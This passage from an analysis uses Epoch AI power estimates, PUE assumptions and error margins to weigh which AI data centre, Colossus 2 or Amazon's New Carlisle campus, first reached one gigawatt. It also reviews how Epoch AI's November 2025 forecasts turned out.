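Epoch AI's October figures for Colossus 2 imply a PUE of about 1.35 (1,680 MW of facility power divided by 1,246 MW of IT power), which gives a better conversion than the default of 1.4. At that ratio, the site had 661 MW of facility power on 6 April and 1,276 MW on 15 June. If it grew steadily between those dates, it passed a gigawatt around 15 May, five days later than at the default PUE. SpaceX described the expansion as unfinished on 1 June, so the site may not have reached a gigawatt until early June.

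The IT power dates are harder to put in order. New Carlisle needed both buildings 17 and 18 to pass a gigawatt, since one alone would have brought the site to only about 974 MW. Epoch AI's date of 19 October for the pair comes from a rule of thumb, and no published image confirms it.

On 15 June, Colossus 2 was 54 MW short of a gigawatt, a gap that about 24,000 more GB300 processors would fill. If it grew steadily from then to the 28 October estimate that Winer reported, it would have reached a gigawatt in early July. But SpaceX adds chips in large blocks, so the site could have stayed just below a gigawatt for months. All but nine of the 135 days between 15 June and 28 October fall before 19 October, which favours Colossus 2, but the evidence is too weak to show which site was first.

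Colossus 2 was most clearly the first site to reach one gigawatt when measured by GPU server power. It had about 1,093 MW in October, compared with about 910 MW at New Carlisle, and no other single site in the database had reached one gigawatt by late November.

Colossus 2 probably also came first by average use. At the typical 60–80% of capacity, its 1,680 MW would average at least 1,008 MW, while New Carlisle's 1,244 MW would average at most 995 MW. At 90% of capacity, the figure Amazon gave Indiana's regulator, New Carlisle would have averaged 1,120 MW from October but 983 MW in March.

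Supply and cooling do not allow a fair comparison, because New Carlisle draws on the public grid and has little visible cooling equipment.

Some reports have confused facility power with IT power. Data Center Richness wrote that Epoch AI's timeline showed when each campus would reach a gigawatt of IT power, but Epoch AI defines that milestone by facility power. At New Carlisle, the two measures give dates about seven months apart.

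### Adding Colossus 1 to Colossus 2

Together, xAI's two Memphis sites had 579 MW of IT power and about 811 MW of facility power on 17 January. Their combined computing capacity of 554,000 H100e exceeded the 471,000 at New Carlisle, Amazon's largest campus.

If growth was steady, SpaceX's two sites together reached a gigawatt of facility power in late February, about a month before New Carlisle did. On the same assumption, their combined IT power passed a gigawatt in early May, months before Colossus 2 or New Carlisle did alone. SpaceX would probably have been first by both measures if it could count both sites while each rival could count only one.

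Amazon was first if its sites can also be added together, since New Carlisle and Madison County had a combined gigawatt of facility power by 23 December 2025. They passed a gigawatt of IT power in March, when New Carlisle's next five buildings opened. These two campuses are much farther apart than the Memphis sites, so SpaceX could still be first if only nearby sites can be combined.

With no limit on the distance between sites, Google was far ahead of both. The 13 Google sites that Epoch AI lists as running in January had a combined 1,965 MW of IT power, and Google's total had passed a gigawatt around March 2025. Google has not reported using all of these sites for one training run.

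### What an error of 40% could change

If Epoch AI's January figure for Colossus 2 was too low by its usual error factor of 1.4, the site had

239 MW × 1.4 = 335 MW

of IT power, a third of a gigawatt. (The result matches the facility power estimate only because the error factor and the default PUE are both 1.4.) Facility power would then have been about 470 MW. For Musk's claim to be true of Colossus 2, the facility estimate would have to be too low by a factor of three, or the IT estimate by a factor of 4.2. Larger errors than 1.4 do occur, but SpaceX's disclosure of about 110,000 processors in the first cluster makes one of that size very hard to believe.

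The combined Memphis total is closer to a gigawatt. If Epoch AI had underestimated it by 23%, the two sites would have had a gigawatt of facility power on 17 January. An error of that size is unlikely, because SpaceX's total of 0.7 GW of compute power in late March agrees closely with Epoch AI's figures.

Amazon's New Carlisle campus could also have reached one gigawatt first, before Musk's January announcement, if Epoch AI's estimate is too low. Its estimated facility power in December was 751 MW, and the top of the usual error range is 1.4 times that, or 1,051 MW. At that level, the campus was already above one gigawatt more than three weeks before the announcement. Epoch AI knows less about power use at New Carlisle than at Colossus 2, so a large error is more plausible there.

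Which site came first in the spring is much less certain than the conclusion about January. Epoch AI's March estimate for New Carlisle is only 9% above a gigawatt. If the true figure was 10% lower, the campus would not have passed a gigawatt of facility power until buildings 17 and 18 opened around October, and Colossus 2 would have been first by months.

New Carlisle had a gigawatt of facility power in March only if its peak PUE was at least 1.10. The PUE could have been lower, because Amazon cools most of the buildings with outside air, which needs little electricity in cool weather. At 1.09, Google's average for 2025, the campus would have had 992 MW. Peak PUE is normally higher than the average, so 1.2 is still the better assumption, but the margin over a gigawatt is small.

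An error in Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 could not by itself put the site ahead of New Carlisle. Even if the estimate was too low by a factor of 1.4, the site's facility power on 6 April would have been about 925 MW. Colossus 2 could have been first only if New Carlisle passed a gigawatt later than 23 March.

New Carlisle's estimated lead is 53 days, and a delay of that length is plausible. Epoch AI had used similar evidence to date two buildings at Abilene, and its correction moved that date back by about 52 days.

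In June 2026 Epoch AI expected 80% of its dates for record-setting sites to be within three months of the true date. Its later analysis of IT power gives a margin of six months. If the errors at the two sites are independent and normally distributed, New Carlisle has about a 70% chance of having been first with the three-month margin and 60% with the six-month one. This calculation is rough because it treats the Colossus 2 date as more uncertain than the April and June images suggest.

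### How the November 2025 forecasts turned out

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast when five sites would pass a gigawatt of facility power. All five forecasts were too early.

| Site | Forecast | Estimated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | About 23 March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026, probably May |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Fayetteville) | March 2026, borderline | Not reached; no further growth expected |
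| Prometheus | May 2026 | Not reached; projected for January or July 2027 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | About November 2026 |

The forecasts appear to have put New Carlisle and Colossus 2 in the right order, although both sites were two to three months late. Abilene was about four months late but will probably pass a gigawatt well before Prometheus, which Epoch AI had expected to reach that level first.

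New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene missed because they were late, and lateness partly explains the miss at Prometheus. Fairwater Atlanta missed because it is too small. Epoch AI puts the finished site at 636 MW of IT power, so it would need a PUE of almost 1.6 to reach a gigawatt.

Epoch AI made both the forecasts and most of the later estimates, so these outcomes do not independently test the forecasts. The result for Abilene is firmer because Oracle disclosed how many buildings it had delivered by September.

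Even with the delay, SpaceX built faster than its rivals. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at Colossus 2 to 28 February 2025, so the site took about 14 and a half months to reach a gigawatt of facility power, compared with the roughly 12 months implied by the November forecast. New Carlisle took about 25 months from its first land clearing, and Abilene about 29. xAI started with a finished warehouse, which helped, but a record for construction speed would be much easier to defend than the claim Musk made in January.

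### How Colossus 2 became the largest site in November 2026

Amazon's New Carlisle campus was the largest site by IT power from June 2025 until 15 June 2026, when Colossus 2 overtook it with 946 MW to its 910 MW. New Carlisle regained first place on 19 October, the date Epoch AI assumes for buildings 17 and 18. On 6 November, Epoch AI still ranked New Carlisle first at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second at 946 MW.

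That same day, Epoch AI published a report on Huawei's Horinger site that called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data centre, according to the summary on Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is consistent with the chart because the report compared computing capacity, while the chart compared IT power. Just before the November revision, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 1,112,000 H100e and New Carlisle at 818,000.

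In late November, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put the site in first place. The new estimate describes the site as it was on 28 October. Amazon's New Carlisle campus therefore regained the lead for nine days at most, although Epoch AI's published ranking showed it in first place for weeks. If Colossus 2 had already passed 1,037 MW by 19 October, New Carlisle never regained the lead.

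The revision changed which site led only when measured by IT power. At a PUE of 1.4, Colossus 2 already had more facility power than New Carlisle under the old estimate. Colossus 2 had also led by computing capacity since 15 June. According to Epoch AI's current dates, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta had taken that record one day earlier, when its third and fourth buildings opened, but Epoch AI's estimates are not precise enough to show that it held the record for a day.

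Colossus 2 leads Amazon's New Carlisle campus by 20% in IT power, well within the usual error, so New Carlisle could still be larger. Colossus 2's lead in computing capacity is more certain, at 80% over New Carlisle and 45% over Abilene, which is second by that measure.
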